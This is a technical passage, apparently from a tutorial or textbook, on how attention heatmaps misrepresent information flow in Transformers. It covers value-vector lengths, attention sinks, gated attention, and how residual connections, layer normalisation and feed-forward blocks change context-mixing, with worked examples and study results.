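A large weight on a short vector therefore passes on little.

Suppose that position 3 attends to tokens 1, 2 and 3 in a head called A:

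| Token | Weight | Transformed value vector | Contribution | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0, −0.08, 0) | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.1 | (2, 0, −2, 0) | (0.2, 0, −0.2, 0) | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.1 | (0, 1, 0, −1) | (0, 0.1, 0, −0.1) | 0.14 |

Token 1 has eight times the weight of token 2, but token 2's vector is twenty times as long. Token 1 therefore contributes the least of the three tokens, although a heatmap of this head would highlight almost nothing else.

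### Separators and punctuation in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much the lengths vary by running the standard BERT model, with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 pairs of consecutive Wikipedia paragraphs. In an average head, the standard deviation of $\|f(x)\|$ was 22 per cent of its mean. In the most uneven head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. Most of this variation comes from the value and output matrices, because the hidden states that enter them differ less in length.

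Clark et al. (2019) found that BERT's start token, separators, commas and full stops receive very large attention weights. Yet changing the weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions of blanked-out words. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when no other token is useful, and that this attention does nothing. The weights alone could not confirm this, because a head can pass on a lot or a little from a token with a weight of 0.9.

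Measured by length, the contributions of all these tokens were generally small. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of the transformed value vector suggests why:

| Token | Correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Start token | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The separator tends to get its largest weights where its vector is shortest, so the product of the two stays small. This supports the explanation by Clark et al. and accounts for their finding that the weights on the separator made little difference.

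In BERT, rarer words had longer transformed value vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and the average length of its vector was 0.75, but the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. Without special tokens and punctuation, the two correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Common words therefore seem to contribute less mainly because their vectors are shorter, and when two words are equally bright in a heatmap, the rarer one will usually have contributed more.

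### Word alignment in translation

Several earlier papers had used the attention weights of Transformers to match words with their translations, and found the matches noisy. Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether the lengths of the words' contributions would give cleaner matches. They trained a German-to-English Transformer with six encoder layers, six decoder layers and four heads per layer, repeating the training five times from different random starting values. They fed it the correct English translation word by word, and matched each English word with the German word that had the highest weight or, for comparison, the longest contribution.

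The alignment error rate compares these matches with alignments made by people, and a perfect score is 0. The last two rows show results for programs built specifically for word alignment.

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, average over layers | 68.5 |
| Lengths, average over layers | 60.4 |
| Attention weights, best layer | 29.8 |
| Lengths, best layer | 25.0 |
| fast_align | 28.4 |
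| GIZA++ | 21.0 |

Much of the improvement came from the token that marks the end of the German sentence. It often received large attention weights but had a short vector, much like BERT's separator.

These figures come from matching each German word with the English word the decoder has just read, which is usually not the word it is about to produce. When the decoder has read "a" and is about to write "student", heads in the early layers attend to the German "ein" and heads in the later layers to "Schüler". When German words were matched with the English word about to be produced, even the best layer had an error rate of 41.4 by length and 47.7 by weight. The most accurate alignments, from the second layer, concern a word already in the translation, so they are of limited use for explaining the model's next choice.

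Comparison with human alignments also tests plausibility, because the alignments record which words people would match. The lower error rate suggests that vector lengths show more accurately which words the attention step connects, but it does not establish that the translation depended on those connections.

### Adding up the heads

People often average the attention maps of a layer's heads to get a single picture. Suppose that the layer with head A also has a head B, which gives tokens 1, 2 and 3 the weights 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Its transformed value vectors are (0, 2, 0, −2), (−0.3, 0, 0.3, 0) and (1, 0, 0, −1). What token $j$ adds at position $i$ across all heads is

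$$c_{ij} = \sum_{h} \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} f^{(h)}(x_j)$$

| Token | Mean weight | From head A | From head B | Sum | Length of sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | (0.08, 0, −0.08, 0) | (0, 0.2, 0, −0.2) | (0.08, 0.2, −0.08, −0.2) | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.35 | (0.2, 0, −0.2, 0) | (−0.18, 0, 0.18, 0) | (0.02, 0, −0.02, 0) | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.20 | (0, 0.1, 0, −0.1) | (0.3, 0, 0, −0.3) | (0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.4) | 0.51 |

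The two heads' contributions from token 2 nearly cancel, so it adds almost nothing despite a mean weight of 0.35. From highest to lowest, the tokens rank 1, 2, 3 by mean attention weight but 3, 1, 2 by contribution.

Averaging the weights across heads would be valid if each token had the same transformed value vector in every head, because that vector could then be factored out of the sum. But each head has its own value and output matrices, so a weight of 0.6 applies to different vectors in different heads. Averaging the vectors' lengths also fails because it ignores their directions, so the vectors have to be added before their length is measured. Token 2 contributes 0.28 through head A and 0.25 through head B, so averaging lengths would make it look nearly as important as token 3, which contributes 0.14 and 0.42.

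When Kobayashi and colleagues compared layers of the translation model, they first added the vectors from different heads. They analyzed BERT's separators and punctuation one head at a time, so those results don't account for any cancellation between heads.

The choice of method made about a fivefold difference when Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) measured how much a position in BERT draws on itself, using Wikipedia text. When they averaged the attention weights over heads, a position gave 2.9 per cent of its attention to itself. When they summed the heads' vectors and compared lengths, the position contributed 14.8 per cent of what attention passed on to it, before the residual connection added the old hidden state. The difference reflects both the lengths and the directions of the vectors, and the figures do not separate the two.

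Token 2 still contributes to each head's output when those contributions cancel. If head B were removed, nothing would offset the 0.28 from head A, so the effect of removing a head depends on what the other heads add.

### Attention sinks

In language models that write from left to right, the first token of the text usually plays the role that the separator plays in BERT. In many heads, nearly every later position gives most of its weight to this first token, whatever the token is. A position that receives a lot of attention but passes on little content is called an attention sink, and it appears in an attention map as a bright vertical stripe. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also lists sinks in image models and in models that handle both text and images.

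Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that 46 per cent of the 1,024 heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. In the 405-billion-parameter version, 78 per cent of the 16,128 heads did. For most heads of the larger model, a heatmap would therefore mainly show attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text.

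The softmax largely explains why a head can give a high weight to a token with a short value vector. It makes the weights sum to one even when none of the tokens are relevant to the head. If the scores are all equal, every token gets the same weight, and the head adds the average of all their value vectors. To add almost nothing instead, the head can give one position a very high score and a very short value vector.

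One head in the first layer of the language model Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the input. Barbero and colleagues found that the apostrophe had the longest value vector in the head and the marker had the shortest.

How short the vector must be follows from the size of the weights. Say that the sink has a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, that no value vector is longer than $V$, and that the head's output is no longer than $\delta$. The other positions together can add a vector of length at most $\epsilon V$, so the sink's vector $v_s$ can only be as long as

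$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) proved this bound in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. If the sink weight is 0.95, $V = 1$ and the output has length at most 0.05, then the sink's vector has length at most about 0.11.

### The first token's value vector

In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the first token's hidden state is much longer than the others from an early layer on, but its key and value vectors are much shorter. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token still gets high attention scores because its key vector has nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. They compare the token to a bias, a fixed term that takes up surplus attention.

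They tested this idea by training small language models in which every head had an extra learned key that belonged to no token. The value vector for this key was fixed. The table shows how many heads gave an average weight above 0.3 to the extra key or to the first token.

| Length of the extra key's value vector | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|---|
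| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |

When the extra key passed on nothing, it absorbed the surplus attention and the first token was no longer a sink. When attending to the extra key added a long vector, the sink formed at the first token instead. The loss on held-out text was almost the same in all four cases. This is better evidence than the short vectors in Llama 3 alone, because it shows that the length of the value vector influences where the sink forms.

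Gu and colleagues also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so the weights no longer have to sum to one. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent, with a slightly higher loss (3.10 against 3.07). In a smaller model, dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum brought the sinks back. The requirement that the weights sum to one, rather than the exponential function in the softmax, therefore seems to cause the sinks.

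*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a version of this for an artificial task in which a model must gather information from the text at a trigger token and output zero everywhere else. Any softmax-attention model that solves the task must have a sink, but a model can solve it without one if its attention replaces negative scores with zero and does not normalise the rest. The theorem covers only this task, though many heads in language models plausibly do something similar.

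### Why the first position

The sink is usually the first token partly because, in a model that writes from left to right, that token can attend only to itself, so no head can mix other tokens into it. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, gave the 16th token the same restriction in five language models. The share of heads with a sink on that token rose from 0.1 to 74.2 per cent in a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, but only from 3.7 to 15.1 per cent in Mistral 7B. Changing the position information in the first token's key made little difference.

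Extremely long hidden states may also help create attention sinks in some models, but sinks can exist without them. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama 2 the first token's hidden state becomes much longer at the same layer where the sink appears, and infers a direct link. But in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model in which the largest numbers in the hidden states fell from about 1,050 to 125, and the first token still got 29.7 per cent of the attention.

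Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help deep models by keeping heads inactive, which slows the mixing of tokens that could otherwise make the hidden states too similar. In small models they trained, sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and became common with longer texts, as expected from their argument.

They also changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, and the effect spread much further through the hidden states when they removed the marker at the start. This second result is less convincing because the wider spread could partly be a symptom of a model that no longer works properly. When they removed the marker from the input of a small model that had always seen it during training, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Models with sigmoid attention do well without sinks, so sinks may be useful under the softmax but not necessary for a good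 language model.

### What a sink means for a heatmap

An attention sink can pass on almost nothing and still be important, because its weight reduces the weight left for other tokens. For example, if a token with a zero value vector has a weight of 0.9, removing it and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 makes every other token's contribution ten times as large.

Xiao et al. (2023), who coined the term "attention sink", encountered this while trying to save memory by storing only the keys and values of recent tokens. According to the summary in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by orders of magnitude as soon as the first few tokens dropped out of storage. Keeping four of those tokens was enough to bring it back down.

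An erasure test could therefore rank the first token as one of the most important in the text. The token would indeed matter to the computation, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the prediction depended on its meaning. Leaving the sink out of the heatmap can also mislead. If the other weights are rescaled to sum to one, a head that adds almost nothing appears to concentrate on whichever token got most of the remaining 10 per cent.

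Sinks can also mislead people who use attention maps to see which part of an image a model used. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten models that answer questions about images. Some image regions attracted a lot of attention whatever the question, because their keys resembled the key of the sink in the text. When the researchers removed this resemblance, the attention moved back to the text and the models' answers stayed the same, so a map that highlighted these regions would have misrepresented what the answers depended on.

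Some sinks that appear as bright stripes do affect the model's hidden states, however. In image models, Fesser and colleagues found that some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, while others had vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector at every position that attended to them. Setting the short vectors to zero hardly changed the model's final hidden states, but removing the contribution of the longer ones did. Both types produce the same stripe in the attention map, so they can be distinguished only by examining the value vectors and the head's output. Every position in these image models can attend to every other, so the balance between the two types may differ in language models.

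### Models with gated attention

Another way to let a head do nothing is to add a gate that can shut off its output. In the version that Qiu and colleagues recommend, the model computes a set of numbers between 0 and 1 from the hidden state at the receiving position, and multiplies the head's result by them before the output matrix. With $v_j$ as the value vector at position $j$ and $g_i$ as the gate, the contribution becomes

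$$\alpha_{ij}\,(g_i \odot v_j)\, W_O, \qquad g_i = \sigma(x_i W_g)$$

In a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token's average share of the attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the model predicted text slightly better. A gate applied to each value vector before the weighted sum left much of the sink in place, with 29.7 per cent of the attention on the first token. Such a gate depends on the token that supplies the information, so it cannot shut the head off for one receiving position and leave it on for another. Kiya and colleagues mention Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss as recent models from large developers whose designs reflect the growing effort to reduce sinks.

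Attention maps from gated models look cleaner, but they also omit the gate's effect on how much each head passes on. The gate's average value in the 15-billion-parameter model was 0.116, so a head can put a weight of 0.9 on a word and pass on very little of it. In a model without gates, a bright stripe hints that a head may be inactive, whereas the heatmap of an inactive gated head may show an ordinary-looking distribution over words. Gates also do not remove every stripe. In the image models that Fesser and colleagues trained, they removed the sinks with short vectors but increased the number of sinks that spread a shared vector.

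### What the length of a vector leaves out

The length of a token's weighted value vector corrects the most obvious fault of attention weights, which is that they ignore the size of the value vectors. But length, like a weight, has no sign, so it cannot show whether a token counted for or against the answer. It also ignores how the contributions of different tokens combine. If one token adds (1, 0) and another adds (−1, 0), each contribution has length 1, but their sum is zero.

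Part of a length may have nothing to do with the weights at all. The value step adds the same bias $b_V$ to every token, and because the weights sum to one, the head's output always includes $b_V W_O$ in full:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(x_j W_V + b_V)\,W_O = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O + b_V W_O$$

If two tokens have the transformed value vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), both vectors are about 10 long. The head adds 10 to the first coordinate whatever the attention weights are. The weights affect only the second coordinate, which can vary between −1 and 1. Most of each vector's length therefore comes from the constant first coordinate.

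Length also counts every coordinate equally, although later parts of the model may not. In the example with heads A and B, token 3 made the longest contribution, (0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.4), and token 1 added (0.08, 0.2, −0.08, −0.2). If a later head used only the second coordinate, token 1 would matter twice as much as token 3, and if it used only the third, token 3 would not matter at all.

In BERT, layer normalisation starts this unequal treatment right after attention by multiplying each coordinate by its own learned factor. A long contribution vector can shrink a great deal if it lies mostly in coordinates with small factors. For this reason, Kobayashi and colleagues measured lengths after the normalisation in their 2021 paper, and they also included the residual connection.

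## What residual connections, layer normalisation and feed-forward blocks add

The two residual connections, two normalisations and feed-forward block in a BERT layer do not move information between positions, but each can change how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the effect of the first residual connection and first normalisation in 2021, and examined the feed-forward block in a later study.

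### One vector for each input position

Let $c_{ij}$ be what position $j$ adds at position $i$ across all heads. The vector that enters BERT's first normalisation is then

$$y = \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij} + (c_{ii} + x_i)$$

This is already a sum with one vector per input position. The part in brackets belongs to position $i$, which contributes through both attention and the residual connection.

The normalisation is harder to split because it divides by the standard deviation, and the standard deviation of a sum is usually not the sum of the standard deviations. Kobayashi and colleagues solve this by holding the standard deviation at its actual value, the one that the model computed for the complete vector $y$. What remains is easy to split. If $y = \sum_j y_j$, the mean of the coordinates of $y$ is the sum of the means of the parts, $m(y) = \sum_j m(y_j)$, and therefore

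$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \frac{\sum_j y_j - \sum_j m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta = \sum_j g(y_j) + \beta, \qquad g(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

The shift $\beta$ is the same for every text and is not attributed to any position. Every other part of the output is now attributed to a position, and these parts plus $\beta$ add up exactly to the output.

The decomposition is exact as a sum, but this does not mean that removing $y_j$ would change the output by $g(y_j)$, because $s(y)$ would also change and rescale all the other parts.

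### The context-mixing ratio

To summarise the split in one number, Kobayashi and colleagues add up the vectors from all other positions and compare the length of that sum with the length of the position's own part:

$$r_i = \frac{\big\|\sum_{j \neq i} g(c_{ij})\big\|}{\big\|\sum_{j \neq i} g(c_{ij})\big\| + \big\|g(c_{ii} + x_i)\big\|}$$

This is the context-mixing ratio. It is 0 if nothing comes from other positions and 1 if everything does.

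In the example with heads A and B, tokens 1 and 2 together add (0.1, 0.2, −0.1, −0.2) at position 3, and position 3 adds (0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.4) to itself through attention. Suppose position 3's hidden state before attention is (2, −1, 1, −2) and layer normalisation has scaling factors $\gamma$ = (1, 0.25, 1, 0.5).

| What the measure includes | From other positions | From position 3 itself | Ratio |
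|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attention weights | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Attention, by vector length | 0.32 | 0.51 | 38% |
| Attention and residual connection | 0.32 | 3.59 | 8% |
| Attention, residual connection and normalisation | 0.10 | 1.50 | 6% |

The residual connection makes the biggest difference because the old hidden state is several times as long as anything attention adds. Layer normalisation then divides both parts by the standard deviation, about 1.86 here, which leaves the ratio of their lengths unchanged. Multiplying by the factors $\gamma$ does change the ratio, because most of what tokens 1 and 2 add lies in the second and fourth coordinates, where the factors are small.

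The example also shows how poorly the split predicts the effect of removing a part. Without tokens 1 and 2, the standard deviation would fall only to 1.79, and normalisation would make the rest of the vector about 4 per cent longer. Without the old hidden state, the standard deviation would fall to 0.39, and normalisation would make everything that attention added almost five times as long.

The residual connection adds only to a position's own entry in the attention map, so it reduces the importance of the other tokens as a group but doesn't change their order. The normalisation factors $\gamma$ can also change the order, because they shorten some tokens' vectors more than others.

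### Measurements on BERT and RoBERTa

Kobayashi and colleagues calculated the ratio at every position and layer for their Wikipedia texts, after blanking out some of the words. The table gives average ratios for the 12-layer versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a model with the same design but a different training procedure.

| What the measure includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
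| Attention, by vector length | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, residual connection assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Attention and residual connection, by vector length | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Attention, residual connection and normalisation, by vector length | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The assumption that the residual connection counts for half comes from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), who used it to combine attention maps from several layers. This assumption halves the mixing ratio calculated from the attention weights, but it still overstates mixing in these models by a factor of more than two. When the map includes the residual connection and normalisation, nearly all of its bright squares lie on the diagonal, which shows each position's contribution to itself.

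Individual positions in BERT varied widely around these averages, with ratios from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent. The ratio was generally higher in the early layers than in the late ones. In heatmaps of most BERT layers, a bright square away from the diagonal therefore represents a large share of a small contribution, though at some positions attention supplies more than half of the new vector.

The finding holds up well across the 32 models of this family in the study: BERT in five sizes, RoBERTa in two, and 25 copies of the 12-layer BERT trained from different random starting values. The ratio averaged 17.5 per cent across the 25 copies, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The 12-layer BERT had a ratio between 18 and 19 per cent on film reviews, news sentences and sentence pairs for inference. The ratio was highest in the smallest model, the two-layer BERT-tiny, at 37 per cent, compared with 15 per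 cent in the 24-layer BERT-large.

### Why attention adds so little

The residual connection adds the attention result and the old hidden state on equal terms, so the low ratio must come from the attention result being short. One reason that Kobayashi and colleagues give is that the value and output matrices shorten what passes through them. They treat the matrices of all heads as a single matrix, which would be correct only if every head had the same attention weights, and estimate how it changes the length of a random vector:

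$$\frac{\|f(x)\|}{\|x\|} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \sigma_k^2}$$

The $\sigma_k$ are the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its $d$ main directions. A result below 1 means the matrix shortens a typical vector.

| Model | Layers | Estimated change in length | Context-mixing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 1.86 | 37.3% |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 1.24 | 26.4% |
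| BERT-small | 4 | 1.31 | 27.2% |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 0.87 | 18.7% |
| BERT-base | 12 | 0.88 | 18.8% |
| BERT-large | 24 | 0.80 | 14.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 1.30 | 16.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 0.94 | 19.7% |

Within the BERT family, the two columns rise and fall together almost perfectly. RoBERTa-base is an exception. Its matrices lengthen a typical vector by 30 per cent, but its ratio is still lower than BERT-base's, so something else must keep its attention result short. This could be the second reason Kobayashi and colleagues give, that heads put much of their weight on tokens with short value vectors, such as separators. Averaging vectors that point in different directions also produces a shorter vector. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a length of 0.71.

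They also observe that the normalisation gives the old hidden state more weight relative to the attention result. This is true of BERT-large, where the ratio falls from 19.1 to 14.9 per cent, but in RoBERTa-large it falls only from 19.8 to 19.7 per cent.

A low ratio is unsurprising given how these models are trained. The model has to recover the originals of 15 per cent of the tokens, most of which are blanked out and a few of which are replaced with random words. At nearly all other positions the correct word is already in the input, so the model can do well by carrying it forward.

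### Measuring between two normalisations

BERT normalises twice per layer, and the 18.8 per cent figure accounts for only the first normalisation. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) found that including the first normalisation but not the second can be worse than ignoring normalisation altogether. They trained BERT to classify sentiment, combined the contributions from all layers into one score per word, and compared the scores with gradient times input. The table shows the average rank correlation for different versions of the score.

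| What the score includes | Correlation on SST-2 |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 |
| Attention, by vector length | 0.44 |
| The above and the residual connection | 0.73 |
| The above and the first normalisation | −0.21 |
| The above and the second normalisation | 0.77 |

Two other tasks, natural language inference and hate speech detection, showed the same pattern. This is probably because the two normalisations have extreme factors that offset each other. Suppose one token contributes (1, 0) and another (0, 2), and the first normalisation multiplies the first coordinate by 10. Measured at that point, the first token is five times as important as the second. If the second normalisation then multiplies the same coordinate by 0.1, the second token is again twice as important as the first.

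Gradient times input is a questionable standard, since it does badly in some erasure tests on BERT. But a drop from 0.73 to −0.21 is too large to ignore, and it suggests that a vector's length can be misleading wherever the next operation rescales the coordinates. The general finding about BERT does not depend on the normalisation, because including the residual connection alone already lowers the ratio to 22.3 per cent, but the ranking of tokens after the first normalisation is much less reliable.

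Modarressi and colleagues left out what the feed-forward block adds, because its activation function cannot be split over a sum as normalisation can. The block still affects their scores indirectly, through the standard deviation in the second normalisation.

### Models that normalise before attention

The split becomes simpler in models that normalise before the attention step, as most current language models do:

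$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_{j \neq i}\sum_h \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} f^{(h)}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_j)\big) + \left[x_i + \sum_h \alpha_{ii}^{(h)} f^{(h)}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_i)\big)\right]$$

Each normalisation now acts on the hidden state of a single position, and no normalisation follows the sum. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) fold the normalisation into the value step by treating it as a fixed matrix, again with the standard deviation held at its actual value. The same split works for RMSNorm, the variant used in Llama and Qwen, which replaces the standard deviation with the root mean square of the coordinates and usually omits the centring and the shift.

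The lengths behave differently, however, because every normalisation in BERT resets the hidden state to a similar length. With normalisation first, nothing resets it, so it can grow from layer to layer. Attention works on a normalised copy, so the length of the vector it adds does not depend on that growth. If all the hidden states in the example were ten times as long, attention would add the same vectors, and the ratio would drop from 8 per cent to 1 per cent. A low ratio in a late layer may therefore reflect what earlier layers have added more than the attention step itself.

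For example, if 100 blocks each add a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the earlier ones, the hidden state has length 10, and the next vector of length 1 is only a tenth as long. Training could make up for this by enlarging the weights in later layers, but most models are trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*).

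Csordás and colleagues compared the lengths of the attention and feed-forward outputs with the length of the hidden state in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten mathematical word problems. The relative lengths of both outputs stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, then dropped sharply around the middle, with attention falling the most, and rose again only in the last few layers. Gradual growth of the hidden state would not by itself produce such a sudden drop. These ratios differ from context-mixing ratios because the attention output includes what a position passes to itself.

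Csordás and colleagues also measured the direction of each block's output relative to the hidden state it joins. An output that points along the hidden state strengthens what is there, while one that points against it removes something. The context-mixing ratio cannot distinguish these cases. In Llama, after a short early phase of strengthening, the layers in the first half mostly removed things, and those in the second half mostly strengthened them. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reports the same shift from removing to strengthening in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, usually between 60 and 70 per cent of the way through the layers. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that a block that writes something new while removing something old would make this measure less clear.

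Ferrando and Voita build direction into the score itself. If the vectors $z_1, z_2, \dots$ sum to $y$, each scores by how much closer it is to $y$ than the zero vector is:

$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\; 0\big)$$

$\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, and dividing each score by the total of all scores turns it into a share. In the example, the complete vector before normalisation is (2.4, −0.7, 0.9, −2.6). The old hidden state gets 90 per cent, position 3's attention to itself gets 10 per cent, and tokens 1 and 2 get nothing. Tokens 1 and 2 do change the result, but half of that change pulls the second and third coordinates back towards zero, which counts in the score as moving away from the result. A token that corrects something already in the hidden state can therefore be left out of the explanation.

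Ferrando and Voita ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,000 sentences of web text and found that heads in the lower layers contributed noticeably to the hidden state more often than heads in the upper layers. The feed-forward blocks also became less important towards the top, except for the one in the last layer. This matches the trend in Llama 3.1, although the two studies measure different things.

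### How a feed-forward block changes the mixture

A feed-forward block processes one position at a time, but the vector it receives already mixes contributions from many positions. The block applies an activation function to each of the inner numbers between its two matrices. This function can preserve one position's contribution and suppress another's.

Take a block with two inner numbers and an activation that sets negative numbers to zero:

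| | First inner number | Second inner number |
|---|---|---|
| From the position itself | −2 | 0.2 |
| From other positions | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Sum | −1.7 | 0.6 |
| After the activation | 0 | 0.6 |

Before the activation, other positions account for 20 per cent of the mixture, measured by vector length. The activation sets the first number to zero, which removes most of what the position itself contributed, and leaves the second number, two thirds of which comes from other positions. If all the signs were reversed, the activation would remove the second number, and the share from other positions would fall from 20 to 13 per cent. The same block can therefore increase mixing on one text and reduce it on another.

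To measure this in real models, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, needed a way to divide the activation's output among the positions. They used integrated gradients with zero as the starting point. For one inner number with the parts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the sum $x$, the calculation has a short answer, because the activation $g$ depends only on the sum and $g(0) = 0$:

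$$\mathrm{IG}_j = x_j \int_0^1 g'(tx)\,dt = x_j\,\frac{g(x)}{x}$$

All parts of an inner number are scaled by the same factor, so each position keeps its share of that number. The mixture changes only because the factor differs between inner numbers. The parts again add up exactly to the output.

As with the normalisation, the split does not show what would happen without a given part. If an inner number receives 2 from the position itself, 0.5 from other positions and −2 from the block's bias, the output is 0.5, but it would be 0 without the other positions. The formula assigns 2 to the position itself and 0.5 to the others, which does not show that the number is active only when the others contribute.

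### What feed-forward blocks amplify

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to eleven BERT and RoBERTa models and to two small language models, GPT-2 and OPT, which apply layer normalisation before each attention or feed-forward block. They measured how much each operation changed the map of contributions as 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after it. Averaged over layers, the feed-forward step changed the map by 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, and normalisation changed it by 0.27 in BERT and 0.38 in GPT-2. The feed-forward step changed the map most in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2.

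They then picked the 50 pairs of tokens in each layer whose connection the feed-forward step had strengthened most. Many of these pairs recognisably belong together, as pieces of a single word ("trans" and "cend"), compounds ("soap opera") or parts of a name. When BERT had to fill the gap in "Tokyo is the capital of …", the feed-forward step in its last layer strengthened the contribution from "Tokyo" to the gap. An attention map of that layer would not show this, because the change happens after attention.

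The proportions are only a rough guide, because one researcher assigned the pairs to categories that the team had chosen after a first look at strongly amplified pairs. Randomly chosen pairs and randomly chosen neighbours did look different, though, and how often two tokens occur together hardly predicted which pairs the step strengthened (correlations of 0.06 to 0.14).

The residual connection and layer normalisation after the feed-forward step undo much of its change to the map, leaving it close to what it was before. In most layers, the vector carried around the step by the residual connection is more than twice as long as the step's output. The normalisation then shrinks the coordinates in which that output is largest. Kobayashi and colleagues think this points to redundant processing in the Transformer layer.

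Their own data suggest that the effect may be smaller than it appears. When they ignored the 1 per cent of coordinates with the smallest normalisation factors, seven or eight out of 768 in BERT, the average change in BERT dropped from 0.21 to 0.09, and the one in GPT-2 dropped from 0.15 to only 0.02. Most of the apparent effect therefore comes from a few very large coordinates that the model then scales down. Such coordinates strongly affect vector length, as they did between BERT's two normalisations in the *GlobEnc* results. Some of the apparent cancellation between components may come from measuring at a point where length is a poor measure of influence.

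There is some evidence that feed-forward blocks also counteract attention in larger decoders. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports the effective rank of the hidden states (roughly, the number of independent directions over which they spread) at a bottleneck layer of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Attention raised it by 5.4 per cent on average and the feed-forward block lowered it by 6.6 per cent. Both models showed this rise and fall on all three question sets. Effective rank does not show which position contributed what, so this supports opposing effects only in a general way.

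### Whether a small contribution is an unimportant one

Attention can still matter when the ratio is only 18.8 per cent, because later parts of the model do not respond to the vector's overall length. Suppose that a later component adds the first coordinate of position 3 to three times the second, and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. Position 3 by itself, with its old hidden state included, has (2.3, −0.9, 1, −2.4), which gives −0.4. Tokens 1 and 2 add 0.7, which changes the output from "no" to "yes", although their contribution makes up only 8 per cent of the vector by length.

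BERT's handling of blanked-out words suggests that a low ratio does not mean context is unimportant. Every blank starts as the same token, so information about which word is missing can come only from other positions. In the middle and late layers, Kobayashi and colleagues found ratios of 19 to 30 per cent at the blanks, compared with 15 to 20 per cent over all tokens. The ratios are higher at the blanks, as one would expect, but most of the vector's length in these layers still comes from the position's own previous hidden state.

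That old hidden state also contains what attention brought in at earlier layers, so small amounts add up. If each of BERT's 12 layers replaced 18.8 per cent of a position's vector, $0.812^{12}$, or about 8 per cent, of the original would remain at the end. The same calculation gives 39 per cent for the two layers of BERT-tiny and 2 per cent for the 24 layers of BERT-large, which would therefore end up with the most mixing overall despite having the least per layer. This is a rough estimate, since vector lengths do not combine like percentages, the ratio varies between layers and some of a token's own information can return through other positions. But it shows how each layer's map can be nearly diagonal while the final vector depends on the whole text.

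Brunner and colleagues showed that one can often recover the input token from BERT's hidden state at its position, most reliably in the early layers. So even if the original token contributes only a modest share of the hidden state's length, that may be enough to preserve the word's identity.

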